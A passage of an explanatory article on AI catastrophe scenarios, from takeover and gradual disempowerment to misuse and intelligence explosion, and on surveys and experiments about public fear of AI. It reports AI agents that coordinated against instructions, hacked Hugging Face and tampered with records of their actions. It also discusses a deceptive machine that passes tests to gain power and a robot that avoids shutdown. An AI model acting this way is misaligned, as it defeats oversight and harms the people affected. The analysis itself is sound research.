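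Christiano later agreed with readers that robot armies are an important part of the abrupt version, and that it resembles *The Terminator* more than the slow one does. But he was reluctant to emphasise them because he expected humans to lose in some easier way before machines could defeat a united humanity in open war.

He has also explained why people might be unable to undo the change. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he said that most actors in the world would by then be machines, which would not want humans to reverse it. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a recorded discussion, he said the most likely scenario is one in which very few humans understand the domains that matter most. That is quite different from a clever machine outwitting otherwise competent people.

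### Institutions that no longer need people

Kasirzadeh proposed a scenario that does not require any especially powerful AI system. Under her accumulative hypothesis, many smaller harms weaken society over time until an ordinary shock causes it to collapse permanently. She contrasts this with the usual view, which she calls the decisive hypothesis because it expects one abrupt event. She compares the accumulating harms to greenhouse gas emissions, which look minor individually but add up to a serious problem.

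Her example is set in 2040. AI-made propaganda has ruined public debate, and criminals use household devices to attack power grids. Governments watch everyone, so nobody trusts them. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and few of the promised new ones have appeared. These problems make each other worse, since unemployed and frightened people are easier to manipulate, and a government facing unrest spends more on surveillance. The figures are not forecasts. She uses the example to show how harms that society could survive separately might be fatal together, just as one power station's failure can overload the next.

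Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a quieter scenario. They argue that economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but mainly because these institutions can't function without human work. Someone can buy a coffee because thousands of farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and the buyer can pay because somebody needs their work too. Labour has received about 60% of American national income for over a century. Even brutal governments have needed soldiers, farmers and clerks, and have tended to collapse when they failed to meet their people's basic needs.

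AI could end companies' and states' dependence on people. A company that keeps humans in charge of every decision will lose customers to one that lets machines decide faster. Workers stop learning skills that machines will soon have, which makes the next round of replacement easier. A state that is funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to citizens whose labour it no longer taxes. People could try to use the state to protect their economic position, but the companies that benefit from replacing them would use their growing wealth to influence the state and public opinion.

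Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people remain comfortable, perhaps on a basic income, while machines direct a growing share of the economy towards purposes that mean nothing to humans. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them. This could end in extinction without anyone deciding to kill people. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) therefore classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents, with no single defining event.

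The obvious objection is that if every AI system faithfully obeys a human owner, some humans remain in control, even if most don't. Kulveit's group replies that obedient systems are not enough, because an owner who holds back for the sake of human welfare will lose to one who doesn't. This reply is more convincing the stronger the competition is. A government that can tax, license and forbid may be better able to resist competitive pressure than the group assumes, at least until companies capture it.

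*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies another assumption in both gradual accounts: that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. This is particularly a problem for the accumulative version, because a society with failing power grids and an unstable economy may be unable to keep building the data centres that further AI progress would require.

### People who use AI as a weapon

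In the misuse scenario, a terrorist group, a government or a lone individual uses AI to cause harm that would otherwise take more skill or more people. Biological attacks get the most attention because a pathogen can spread far beyond where someone releases it.

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, but it failed when it tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s. It turned to a nerve agent, which killed 13 people on the Tokyo underground in 1995. Those who fear misuse argue that AI could supply the expertise such a group lacks. Sceptics answer that laboratory work also takes practical skill and equipment, which a chatbot can't provide.

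Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, give a reason why better AI might favour the attacker. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies itself and spreads on its own, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, transport it and give it to one person after another. In computer security, the defender can also work at machine speed, so the two sides may stay more evenly matched.

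Misuse could easily be catastrophic without ending humanity, because a pandemic that killed a large share of people would still leave survivors who could rebuild. A permanent catastrophe from misuse is more likely to be political. The same paper warns that a company or state with a large lead in AI could escape the checks that rivals, courts and officials now impose, and that a ruler who has automated the state needs fewer people to cooperate. The happier ending of *AI 2027*, in which a small committee is in charge, comes uncomfortably close to this concentration of power.

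### The case that AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject the assumption of rapid change behind most of these scenarios. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world greatly, but over decades. They treat inventing a method, building useful products and adopting those products as separate steps. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. Hospitals, banks and armies have even more reason to adopt AI slowly when a mistake can kill someone.

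They also reject the assumption that intelligence leads to power. A system gets power when people give it access, money and authority, and people can withhold these until it has proved reliable in less important work. A machine that took instructions as literally as the paperclip maximiser does would fail at simple tasks long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. They think that many future jobs will consist of supervising AI, and that caution isn't always a competitive disadvantage, since self-driving car companies with poor safety records have tended to fall behind careful ones.

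This answers the paperclip example well, but it works less well against Bostrom's deceptive machine, which passes every small test in order to be given the larger job. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as a problem that engineers can study and guard against. They may be right, but that depends on how good the tests are. Their argument about slow adoption also applies less well inside AI companies, where, as Chan and colleagues point out, a developer can use an improved system in its own research almost immediately. But Chan and colleagues concede that even superhuman systems might not speed up technology much in general, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time.

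Yann LeCun, who puts the risk at effectively zero, has long argued that language models lack a proper understanding of the physical world and will not lead to human-level intelligence. He also thinks people wrongly assume that machines will have animal instincts. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 Scientific American article, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that humans want to survive and dominate because they evolved to, and that nobody needs to build such drives into a machine.

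The usual reply to the second objection is instrumental convergence. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gives the example of a robot that fetches coffee. It can't do so if it's switched off, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off even though nobody gave it a fear of death. LeCun answers that engineers could add safeguards to the robot's objectives and correct them when they fail. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether people will get enough chances to correct their mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares think people won't get another chance after the first serious failure.

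In July 2026, according to Chan and colleagues, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents coordinated on cybersecurity tests they were supposed to work on separately. They broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. They did this although no one had built in a desire to dominate, which supports Russell's argument. But the damage was limited and people found out, which is roughly what LeCun would expect.

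### Films and research side by side

The Terminator films differ most clearly from the research scenarios. The entries in the last column follow from how each scenario works and are not measured probabilities.

| Scenario | Trigger | Speed | Motive | Means | Visibility | Chance of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminator films | A machine awakens and its operators try to switch it off | Weeks until the attack, then decades of war | Fear of humans | Nuclear missiles, then robots | Obvious to all | Good; humans nearly win |
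| Fast takeover | One system far surpasses people | Minutes to months | An unintended goal that people obstruct | Unknown in advance | Hidden until too late | Almost none |
| Slow failure of control | Machines get very good at raising the wrong numbers | Years or decades | None beyond each system's target | Persuasion and ordinary management | Visible but hard to understand | Falls as people rely on machines more |
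| Abrupt failure of control | A crisis strikes a highly automated society | Long build-up, sudden breakdown | Influence | Control of key systems, including weapons | Hidden until the breakdown | Slim |
| Accumulative collapse | A modest shock to a weakened society | Long build-up, fast collapse | No shared motive | Propaganda, cyberattacks, job losses, surveillance | Each harm is visible, the pattern less so | Good early, none after the collapse |
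| Gradual disempowerment | No single event | Years or decades | Competition | Markets, governments and culture | May look like prosperity | Falls as people lose leverage |
| Deliberate misuse | A person or group decides to attack | Days to years | Hatred or ambition | Pathogens, cyberattacks or seizure of power | Usually clear once it starts | Fair, unless a tyranny becomes permanent |

Researchers' scenarios range from sudden to gradual, so speed alone does not distinguish them from the films. Skynet's war lasts for decades, whereas Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, summarised some researchers' view as the expectation that "one day all humans will wake up dead". No film in the previous section kills everyone that fast, probably because there would be little story to tell. Gradual disempowerment has no decisive day, and the accumulative scenario is slow for years and then abrupt.

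The films and the research scenarios differ more clearly in the machines' motives and in humans' chances of winning. Skynet attacks because it fears people, whereas the machines in the research scenarios mostly harm people while pursuing another goal. Colossus, which takes over because it was instructed to prevent war, would fit easily into Bostrom's book. Almost nobody who studies a superhuman takeover expects humans to fight back for thirty years and nearly win, as they do against Skynet. Forster's *The Machine Stops*, in which people are comfortable and helpless, is closer to gradual disempowerment than any of the robot wars.

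Some researchers also doubt that there would be a single machine to fight. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the Next Intelligence Explosion*, call the idea of one mind bootstrapping itself to godlike intelligence "almost certainly wrong in its most fundamental assumption". They expect intelligence to grow as a society of many systems and people. If they are right, Skynet is less plausible, but gradual disempowerment remains a concern because it also involves many systems.

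### Can AI speed up its own development?

The fast takeover depends on a rapid takeoff, a possibility that received its most prominent endorsement yet in a September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues. The paper has more than twenty authors, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, but not LeCun. Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. They conclude from preliminary evidence that one is possible, but do not claim that one has begun.

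The paper focuses on a version of Good's loop that involves only software. New chips take years to manufacture, but a developer can use a better program at once. To estimate the size of the automated workforce, the paper takes the number of tokens (short pieces of text) that OpenAI's computers can generate in a day, about 10 trillion, and divides it by the roughly 500,000 a model uses to do a day's worth of human research. The result is 20 million researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that AI systems become as good as expert researchers and cost no more to run than today's.

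More researchers do not guarantee faster progress, because ideas get harder to find. The paper models the contest between the two with the equation

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where A is the quality of the software and E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If AI does all the research, E grows in proportion to A, and the growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress speeds up if λ is larger than β, or in other words if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1. Below 1, it gradually slows down.

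Estimates from past AI research average 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. With these values, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the second takes about 3.4 and the third about 2.6. After nine doublings, or roughly 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

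That result is much less certain than its precision suggests. The central estimates of r for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but only one of the three 90% intervals lies entirely above 1. Computing power also grew rapidly in the years the data cover, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from bigger computers. Other omissions make the estimates too low. For example, most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training.

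Even if r is above 1, the loop could stall because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If useful experiments must grow along with the largest models, the available data suggest that software alone can't produce an explosion. Nobody knows yet whether small experiments are informative enough.

Tasks that AI can't do are another obstacle. Suppose a research project takes 100 days and AI reduces 90 of them to almost nothing. The other ten days remain, so the project goes at most ten times faster, however efficient the AI becomes. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a formal model, in which the tasks that people still have to do eventually limit the speedup from efficiency gains alone. For a lasting acceleration, AI must also keep learning to do more kinds of research.

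*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that growth can't become infinitely fast unless the time for one trip around the loop rapidly approaches zero. Large training runs can currently take three months or more, so if every new generation needed one, there could be at most four generations a year. Developers can improve a model between runs, but it is unclear by how much.

The direct evidence is still thin. Anthropic reports that the share of its AI research that its systems completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Chan and colleagues report that the best systems now complete research tasks that take experts hours or days, compared with seconds in 2023. They judge that the productivity gains are not yet large enough for an explosion but are probably approaching that level. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026)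 is more cautious and says it remains unclear how much more efficient self-improving systems can make frontier research. Researchers have no agreed way to measure how much of AI research AI has automated, and the best data belong to companies whose employees helped write the paper.

Christiano has also become more worried. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as having long believed that AI would take off fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. In September he said that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He could hold this view and still expect a gradual takeoff.

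## What do non-experts picture when they think of an AI disaster?

Most polls about AI ask people how worried they are. Someone who answers "very worried" may be imagining killer robots, a faked video of a politician or the end of her own job, and the pollster can't tell which. Fewer studies, almost all from Britain and the United States, let people answer in their own words or ask them about particular stories and culprits. These studies suggest that the idea of a machine takeover is familiar but only a minority bring it up unprompted. People talk more about false information, criminals, or humans forgetting how to think.

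### Naming the causes of human extinction

In the summer of 2024 Rethink Priorities, an American research group, asked adults in Great Britain to list the three things they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. Respondents typed their own answers, without suggestions. *British public perception of existential risks* (Elsey and Moss, 2024) weights the 1,452 usable responses to match the adult population and estimates that 58% of British adults would name climate change, 42% nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction, 37% pandemics, and 25% asteroids or other cosmic events. It estimates that 9% would name AI, slightly fewer than would name natural disasters such as storms and earthquakes.

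Elsey and Moss used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to sort each answer into one of 20 categories, rate how well it fitted, and check the choices again separately. The researchers then went through the results by hand. Answers that mentioned robots, AI or artificial intelligence counted as AI, while answers that mentioned only technology had their own category. The 9% is therefore a reasonable measure of how often AI comes to mind, but we can learn almost nothing from it about what people pictured. Someone who typed "robots" because of *The Terminator* would be in the same category as someone who typed "AI" after reading Bostrom.

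The answers contain no probabilities either. Even people who think extinction is practically impossible were given three boxes to fill, and the great majority of respondents filled all three. This format can also distort comparisons between groups. Voters for Reform UK, a right-wing party, tended to be the most likely to mention AI, which surprised Elsey and Moss because the party's manifesto had not raised the subject. They suggest that Reform voters may have had room to mention AI because they seldom name climate change.

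The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that tries to make the public aware of the risk, has asked a similar question since December 2022. It asks people to list, in order of probability, three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years. Answers such as "robots" and "computers" count as AI, but "technology" does not. In its first American survey, 7% named AI. The share rose to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the fourth survey. Elsey and Moss report a share of about 11% in the Netherlands.

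With 300 respondents per survey, chance alone could explain the rise from 12% to 15%, but not the rise from 7% to 24%. AI has almost certainly become a more common answer among the kind of Americans who take paid surveys on Prolific, the website where the Existential Risk Observatory finds its participants. The size of the rise among Americans generally is less certain. The Observatory calls its method rough. Some participants didn't take every question seriously, some contradicted themselves, and the Observatory doesn't consider the 24% very meaningful by itself.

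It describes people who name AI as "aware" of the risk and everyone else as unaware. That goes too far, because someone can know the argument about AI and still think that three other things are more likely to kill everybody. The Observatory accepts this point but doubts that it makes much difference. It may make a large difference, because nuclear war and climate change could easily take two of the three places, and a person who would have put AI fourth is counted as unaware.

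### Explaining why AI is risky

Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 American adults in June 2025 for *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025). It asked the 57% who rated the risks of AI for society as high or very high for their main reason. The most common answer, from 27% of this group, was that AI would erode human abilities and relationships, for instance by making people lazy or less able to think for themselves. Another 18% worried about false information, 17% about whether people can control AI, and 11% about crime and other malicious uses.

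The 17% who mentioned control, roughly one in ten of all adults, gave the answers closest to a fear of takeover. But a worry about control can also be about regulation. The man Pew quotes to illustrate the category fears that society "will be too slow to regulate and control AI". He expects AI to develop faster than laws and policies, and doesn't mention it having plans of its own.

The American polling company Civiqs separated the two meanings in *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025). It asked people in what ways they thought AI was unsafe and analysed 4,565 typed answers. Mistakes and misinformation came first at 21%, followed by malicious use at 14% and lack of control and regulation at 12%. A category that Civiqs called "AI Becoming Autonomous/Terminator Scenario" accounted for 8%, level with deepfakes and impersonation. If Pew's respondents had similar concerns, much of the 17% probably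 concerned weak regulation rather than AI becoming autonomous.

The 8% figure may understate how many people mentioned a takeover, because Civiqs put each person into a single category based on the concern they expressed most strongly. Somebody who complained at length about deepfakes and added a line about Skynet would not be included in the 8%. But Civiqs also left out people who didn't think AI was unsafe or seemed confused by the question, so the share among all voters would be somewhat lower. An AI system helped sort the answers, though staff reviewed its work.

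The answers in this category come closest to the popular picture. Many respondents named *The Terminator* or Skynet, and Civiqs summarises their fear as AI becoming sentient and acting in its own interests. Some thought it might decide humans were inferior or unnecessary. As in the films, the AI awakens and has a motive, although the motive sounds more like contempt than Skynet's fear of being switched off. Other answers drew less on films. One person thought AI was too primitive to be a problem now but might escape its makers' limits in 10 to 15 years. Another predicted that people would end up serving a superintelligence, "or it will get rid of us", which in effect names both disempowerment and extinction without choosing between them.

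Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that a "notable share" of the open-ended answers in Pew's survey mentioned *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. She said she was struck by how many did, but she gave no percentage, and the main reasons Pew published don't include a category for films. Her remark is good evidence that some respondents mentioned films, but the share could have been one in five or one in fifty.

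People who mention a film when asked about AI are not always describing their main fear. In October 2026 Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, described *The Terminator* to a reporter as a film "where the robots came back and killed everybody" and said that people relate to it. But his biggest concern, according to KSAT's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), was losing his job to self-driving trucks that would run day and night. He also remembered the film as worse than it is, since the humans in it survive and nearly win. He seems to have used the title as shorthand for the worst that machines could do, and many survey respondents may do the same.

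### Reasons for dismissing the danger

People who reject the idea of an AI catastrophe also have to picture something. In 2023 Rethink Priorities showed 1,101 Americans the Statement on AI Risk and asked whether they agreed and why. Its paper *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* analyses the explanations of the 342 who disagreed. One researcher coded the answers by theme, with some answers able to fall under several themes, and another reviewed them.

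| Theme | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will stay in control | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of it | 5.0% |
| The fear is science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% |

Most of these people objected to the Statement's comparison of AI with nuclear war and pandemics, thought that climate change would arrive first, or judged the future by the products they knew. One respondent, for example, couldn't get Siri to take down a text message reliably. Only about ten people mentioned science fiction. Some of them dismissed the fear as something out of a film, and others suspected that films had made other people afraid.

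Among the smaller themes, respondents who thought AI incapable of causing harm often said that it wasn't sentient, or that it had no reason to take over because it didn't feel emotion. Two pointed out that it had no body. These objections are sensible against Skynet but much weaker against the scenarios of Bostrom or of Yudkowsky and Soares, which require neither feelings nor robot soldiers. The Statement doesn't specify a mechanism, and some of these respondents evidently assumed one they had seen in films.

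However, they were only about 17 people (5% of 342). Rethink Priorities also warns that people may not know the true reasons for their opinions and may make up a justification when asked. It did not code the comments of those who agreed with the Statement, so there is no count of what they imagined. Many of them simply repeated that AI was a risk.

### Robots and familiar stories

*Scary Robots*, a 2019 paper by Cave and colleagues, reports a nationally representative survey in Britain in which 42% of respondents gave a plausible definition of AI and 25% thought it meant robots. When respondents in the studies of extinction list "robots" as a cause, they may therefore be thinking of metal soldiers, or they may be using the word for any clever machine.

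Cave and colleagues then presented people with the four hopes and four fears that Cave and Dihal had found in their collection of stories. The narratives about automation were the best known, followed by the idea that AI would become more powerful than humans, which is the core of the takeover story. Only two of the eight narratives, an easier life and a longer one, caused more excitement than concern, so even some of the hopeful stories made people uneasy. Because the researchers supplied the stories, these answers don't show which ones people would have come up with on their own.

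Physical machines seem to make people especially uneasy. Rodriguez (2017), in *Self-driving cars or predictive policing*, describes a survey for the Royal Society in which people in Britain were more scared of AI in household devices and self-driving cars than of systems that predict crime or diagnose disease. This fits the film-makers' preference for robots with bodies. Another explanation is that most people can imagine a car running somebody over more easily than they can imagine a biased crime forecast.

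Both British surveys took place years before ChatGPT. By August 2025 about half of American adults had used a chatbot, according to Civiqs, so people may now picture a chatbot rather than a robot when they think of AI. Pew's and Civiqs' respondents did say a lot about false answers and lazy thinking, which are complaints about chatbots.

### Do people fear the machine or its user?

In September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked American adults whether they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents. Humans using AI concerned 52% more, while 33% chose autonomous agents. Another 12% offered no opinion, and 2% volunteered that there would be no harm.

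This result is more striking because the poll came out on 30 September, after a summer in which OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and the news had been full of warnings about rogue agents. If the public mainly pictured a machine rebellion, this poll would probably have shown it.

The question made people rank two fears, so the 33% who ranked AI acting alone first may not be the only ones who worry about it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from the middle of the same month. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use AI to harm others. Both polls put the two fears in the same order, but the second suggests that a good deal more than 33% of Americans fear AI acting on its own.

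In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 73% of adults were also at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Even if all of the 33% who chose autonomous agents were among them, at least 40% of all adults were concerned about survival without fearing agents more than people. Some of them may have pictured a terrorist with a virus or a government with automated weapons, though the poll had no question about this. The phrase "harm to humanity" could also cover anything from telephone fraud to extinction.

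*What concerns people about AI?*, an article by Travis M. on the website Clearer Thinking, reports a study in which 403 Americans rated 16 possible problems in October 2025, from 0 (not at all concerned) to 4 (extremely concerned). Misinformation came first, then scams and manipulation, then authoritarian control. Jobs came fourth and concentration of power fifth. Killer drones, the item most like a Terminator, were sixth, and handing more and more control to AI systems was seventh. Superintelligence was thirteenth, one place above low-quality AI content.

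Many of the differences in the middle of the ranking are small enough that they could be due to sampling error, so the study can't establish that people fear drones more than a gradual loss of control. But the top three are clearly above the bottom twelve. In all three, people or governments typically use AI against other people, as the majority in Quinnipiac's poll feared.

Superintelligence may have ranked low partly because of its description. Its short definition began with the phrase "hypothetical scenario", while job losses were defined simply as the large-scale replacement of human labour. Half of the participants also read longer descriptions, including a warning that superintelligence "could mean the end of all life on earth". Their average concern across the 16 items was just 0.14 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Travis M. reports this difference only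 for all the items together, so the effect for superintelligence alone might have been different.

Although superintelligence ranked low, its average rating was still above 2, the point labelled "somewhat concerned". So was the average for every other item except the suffering of AI systems themselves. The average correlation between any two items was 0.48, so people who worried more about one risk, such as scams, tended to worry more about others, such as superintelligence.

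### Do people expect it to be sudden?

None of these surveys included questions about how quickly a catastrophe would unfold or what people understand by "the singularity". The claim that the public expects a sudden disaster therefore rests on weak, indirect evidence, mainly the references to films. A respondent who writes "Terminator" may be thinking of the sudden nuclear attack, the decades of war that follow, or just a computer that disobeys.

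Poll questions about speed usually measure something other than how suddenly people expect a disaster to happen. In the AP-NORC poll that prompted the interview with Theusch, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, KSAT reports. Somebody could hold that opinion about the pace of the technology and still expect the damage to take a generation, as many people who worry about children's schooling do. The extinction surveys mention a period of 100 years, which limits when the end might come but leaves open whether it would take a day or most of the century.

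The few individual answers that mention timing differ. One of the Americans who rejected the Statement on AI Risk told Rethink Priorities that AI was not on the level of war, "which can wipe us out in an instant". That person associated sudden destruction with nuclear weapons and saw this as a reason to worry less about AI. A schoolteacher surveyed by Pew Research Center spoke of a takeover, but she described a slow one, in which AI replaces children's curiosity and their ability to solve problems. Researchers picked these quotations as illustrations, so we can't tell from them which expectation is more common. A pollster could find out by asking everyone who names AI as a cause of extinction whether they imagine it taking days, years or decades.

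## Do films and warnings make people more afraid?

Experiments give only weak support to the popular view that films make people more afraid of AI. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru expresses that view in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI*, saying that "pop culture has this huge power to shape peoples' thinking." People who mention *The Terminator* in a survey about AI may have learned their fear from the film, or they may already have been uneasy and used the title to express it. Experiments on news reports and talks have found clearer effects, but several had no comparison group and measured people's answers within minutes or hours.

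### Cultivation theory

In the 1960s and 1970s George Gerbner, a communication scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, developed cultivation theory, which holds that long exposure to media shapes what people think is likely. Television showed far more violence than most viewers met in real life, and Gerbner found that heavy viewers gave higher estimates of their own chance of encountering violence than light viewers did. He proposed that the effect builds up over thousands of hours of similar stories, even if a single programme changes nobody's mind. If the theory holds for AI, someone who has spent decades watching stories about machines rebelling will think a rebellion more likely than someone who hasn't.

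Viewers choose what they watch, so people who already fear intelligent machines may seek out films about them. Something else may also explain both the fear and the viewing. In 1979 the psychologists Anthony Doob and Glenn Macdonald published a door-to-door survey of high-crime and low-crime areas of Toronto. Once they accounted for each area's actual crime rate, the overall link between watching television and fearing violence disappeared.

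The same thing could easily happen with AI. Suppose 40% of people who follow technology news fear a machine takeover, compared with 10% of everyone else, and films make no difference to either group. If 50% of science-fiction fans follow technology news, compared with 20% of other people, then 25% of fans and 16% of other people will fear a takeover. A survey would find that fans are more afraid, even though films had no effect on their fear.

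Experiments avoid this problem because researchers choose at random who sees what. The groups then differ, on average, only in what the researchers showed them.

### Films and "killer robots"

In an experiment published in 2018, Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts, tested whether science fiction affects opinion on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners for a ban call these weapons "killer robots", and their opponents accuse them of using films to scare the public. Young and Carpenter also described the experiment for general readers on the political-science site Good Authority.

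Young and Carpenter asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular films and series they had seen from a list that included several with killer robots. Half answered this question before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so that the films were fresh in their minds, and half answered it afterwards. The survey also tested whether the words "killer robots" changed people's answers. Neither the reminder nor the label made a significant difference in the sample as a whole. In an earlier survey, Carpenter had found that support for a campaign to ban the weapons stayed the same when she used its real name, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

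The exception was people who had seen a great deal of science fiction. They opposed autonomous weapons more than other respondents did, and even more if the questions about films came first. Young and Carpenter call this effect strong but give no figure for it in their summary. The link between viewing and opposition is only a correlation, so it could have arisen in the same way as the one in Toronto. The effect of question order is better evidence because respondents did not choose which questions came first. It suggests that films can influence fans' answers when fans are reminded of them. But the fans were a small part of the sample, and differences within small subgroups often turn out to be due to chance.

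The lack of an overall effect is also less informative than it looks. With about 500 people in each half of the sample, the experiment could have missed a difference of a few percentage points. More importantly, most American adults had surely seen a killer robot on screen long before the survey. Young and Carpenter could compare people who had just thought about such films with people who hadn't, but not with people who had grown up without them. Cultivation theory is about the effects of years of exposure, so this experiment hardly tests it.

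Watching a film about a robot can also make robots seem less strange. The psychologist Markus Appel and his co-authors showed some participants a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role and others a different film. Those who saw the robot film came away with a clearer understanding of humanoid robots, which was associated with a stronger mental link between robots and themselves. They argue that science fiction gives meaning to technologies that people would otherwise find disconcerting. The effect presumably depends on the film, since a friendly robot may affect viewers quite differently from a hostile AI like Skynet.

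Old films can't easily explain recent changes in opinion. *The Terminator* came out in 1984, but the share of American survey participants who name AI as a likely cause of extinction has risen sharply since December 2022. It is now 34%, according to the Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, which tentatively attributes the rise to faster AI progress and media attention to the rogue AI incidents of summer 2026. Films may still have helped people picture what they read in the news.

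### Reading and watching warnings

The Observatory has also tested news reports directly. *Paper summary: the effectiveness of AI existential risk communication* describes the Observatory's first study, led by Alexia Georgiadis. In it, 500 American and Dutch adults estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century, then read an article or watched a video about the danger and estimated again. Fifty people saw each of the ten items. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

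Georgiadis also asked participants, before and after, to list three likely causes of extinction. She counted people as more aware if they added AI to the list or moved it up. Awareness rose in 40% of participants on average, ranging from 26% to 64% depending on the item. Videos had more effect than articles.

The Existential Risk Observatory's *AI x-risk in the news* describes a second study, from April 2023, in which 350 Americans each saw one of seven items. This time they also rated their concern from 0 to 10.

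| Item | Rise in average estimate of extinction risk (percentage points, approximate) | Rise in average concern (0–10 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Time article by Yudkowsky | 11 | 1.3 |
| CNN | 9 | 1.5 |
| CNBC | 9 | 1.3 |
| The Economist | 8 | 1.5 |
| Fox News video | 8 | 0.7 |
| Time article by Barten and Yampolskiy | 4 | 1.3 |
| Fox News article | 4 | 0.9 |

The Observatory suggests that warnings work better when they come from outlets people trust. About 58% of participants had some trust in Fox News, compared with more than 80% for the other outlets. Trust could be the reason, but only 50 people saw each item, and the items also differed in content and length. The Fox News results don't fit this explanation very well, because the video raised concern the least but raised estimates of the chance of extinction about as much as The Economist's item did.

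The warnings also affected opinions on policy. *Unveiling the American public opinion on AI*, the second report on the April survey, found that the share who answered "Yes" to a six-month pause on training systems more advanced than GPT-4 rose from 24% to 39% on average.

Participants answered twice in one sitting, so outside events are unlikely to explain these changes. But participants could probably guess what the researchers were looking for, and some may have given a higher number after the warning to be polite. Thinking about a question for longer can also change the answer. Neither study had a control group that read about something else between the two sets of questions, so we can't tell how much of the rise came from the warning.

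The samples are another weakness. The Observatory found its participants on Prolific. A commenter on *Paper summary* pointed out that Prolific's American users are unusually liberal and educated, and that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. The average change in the whole population could be larger or smaller. The Observatory didn't check whether the effect lasted, although Georgiadis cites earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted.

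A pilot study by Noah Wilson used an even weaker measure, participants' own reports of how their concern had changed. After reading a three-minute article about superintelligence, 52% said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. People may report a change out of courtesy, and they may misremember what they thought before.

### An evening at Harvard

The largest reported rise followed a talk at Harvard University on 11 March 2026 by Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke about the book for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event. Their paper, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, reports that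 the median estimate of existential risk rose from 50% to 70%.

Those figures are approximate because Kestin and Soares report the midpoints of ranges. Respondents chose among seven ranges, and the median moved from 40–60% to the next one, 60–80%. The median can move by 20 points when only a few people change their answers. The mean, also calculated from midpoints, rose by only about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people whose two answers the researchers could match, 54 stayed in the same range, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

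Self-selection helps explain why the estimates were so high even before the talk, when 93% of the 89 people already agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They were also asked to assume in their estimates that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded.

Self-selection also affects the rise, since people who chose to hear Soares may have been readier to believe him than others. About 180 people attended, and half are missing from the matched results. If people who disliked the talk were more likely to leave without answering again, the survey would overstate the talk's effect.

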